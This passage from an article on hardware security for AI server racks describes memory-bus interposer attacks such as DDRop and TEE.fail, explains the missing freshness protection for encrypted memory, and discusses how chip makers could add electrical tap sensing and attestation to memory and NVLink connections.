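Memory is less well protected. Aubrey's list of encrypted connections leaves out the processor's own memory, and on other makers' servers, encrypting memory has not fully protected it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small DDR5 interposer that drops some writes, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypt correctly. The attack affects protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel's TDX it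 can also forge the evidence that a virtual machine is trustworthy.

The missing protection is called freshness, and it has a large overhead. A simple scheme would store an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block of memory, so the processor could recognise an old version of the block. The counters would take an eighth of the memory, about 190 gigabytes for a Vera processor with 1.5 terabytes. The processor would also have to protect the counters from replay, which requires extra reads and writes. More compact schemes exist, but they still add work to ordinary memory accesses.

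Electrical sensing could be most useful here, because it can detect an interposer whatever the device does to the data. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, but the one De Meulemeester and colleagues built for DDRop works at full speed, so checking the configured speed would not expose it. It still adds switches, copper and contacts to the signal path. Nobody appears to have tested a sensor against it, or published a similar device for LPDDR5X modules.

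Protecting memory also helps secure links elsewhere. A secure NVLink or PCIe connection depends on keys and attestation, and the TEE.fail attack obtained an attestation key by tapping a memory bus. If a sensor on the memory bus stopped the processor from using its keys while an interposer was present, it could also protect links it does not monitor.

### What a chip maker would have to add

A processor or GPU maker would need to put the sensing circuit beside the pins, store a reference for every monitored line, and correct for temperature and ageing. The references for all 72 NVLink pairs would take only 72 kilobytes, assuming 1,000 points per profile and one byte per point.

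The maker would also have to include the result in attestation. NVIDIA's attestation service compares a rack's chips, firmware and drivers with known-good values that NVIDIA supplies. Those values can be the same for every copy of a product, but each rack's wiring has its own echo pattern. NVIDIA or the company that assembled the rack would have to record that pattern before delivery, and someone the customer trusted would have to update the record whenever a tray was changed.

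Rubin GPUs already run health checks during idle moments, which could give a sensor time to send test pulses without delaying useful work. NVLink can already route traffic around faults. If the rack could switch off a single suspect link, the GPU would lose less than 3% of its NVLink bandwidth. A false alarm would therefore be much less disruptive than on a memory bus, where the processor might have to stop.

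Makers of fast transceivers have presented their sampling and training circuits as ways to carry more data. Marvell demonstrated a 224 Gb/s transceiver in 2026 over a route that included 0.75 metres of thin copper cable, and emphasised low error rates, power use and cost. Intel has come closest to tap detection, since its director of circuit technology research was on the team behind PACTOR, according to Moore. As of early December 2026, none of Intel, Marvell and NVIDIA appears to have announced a product that checks its links for taps in this way.
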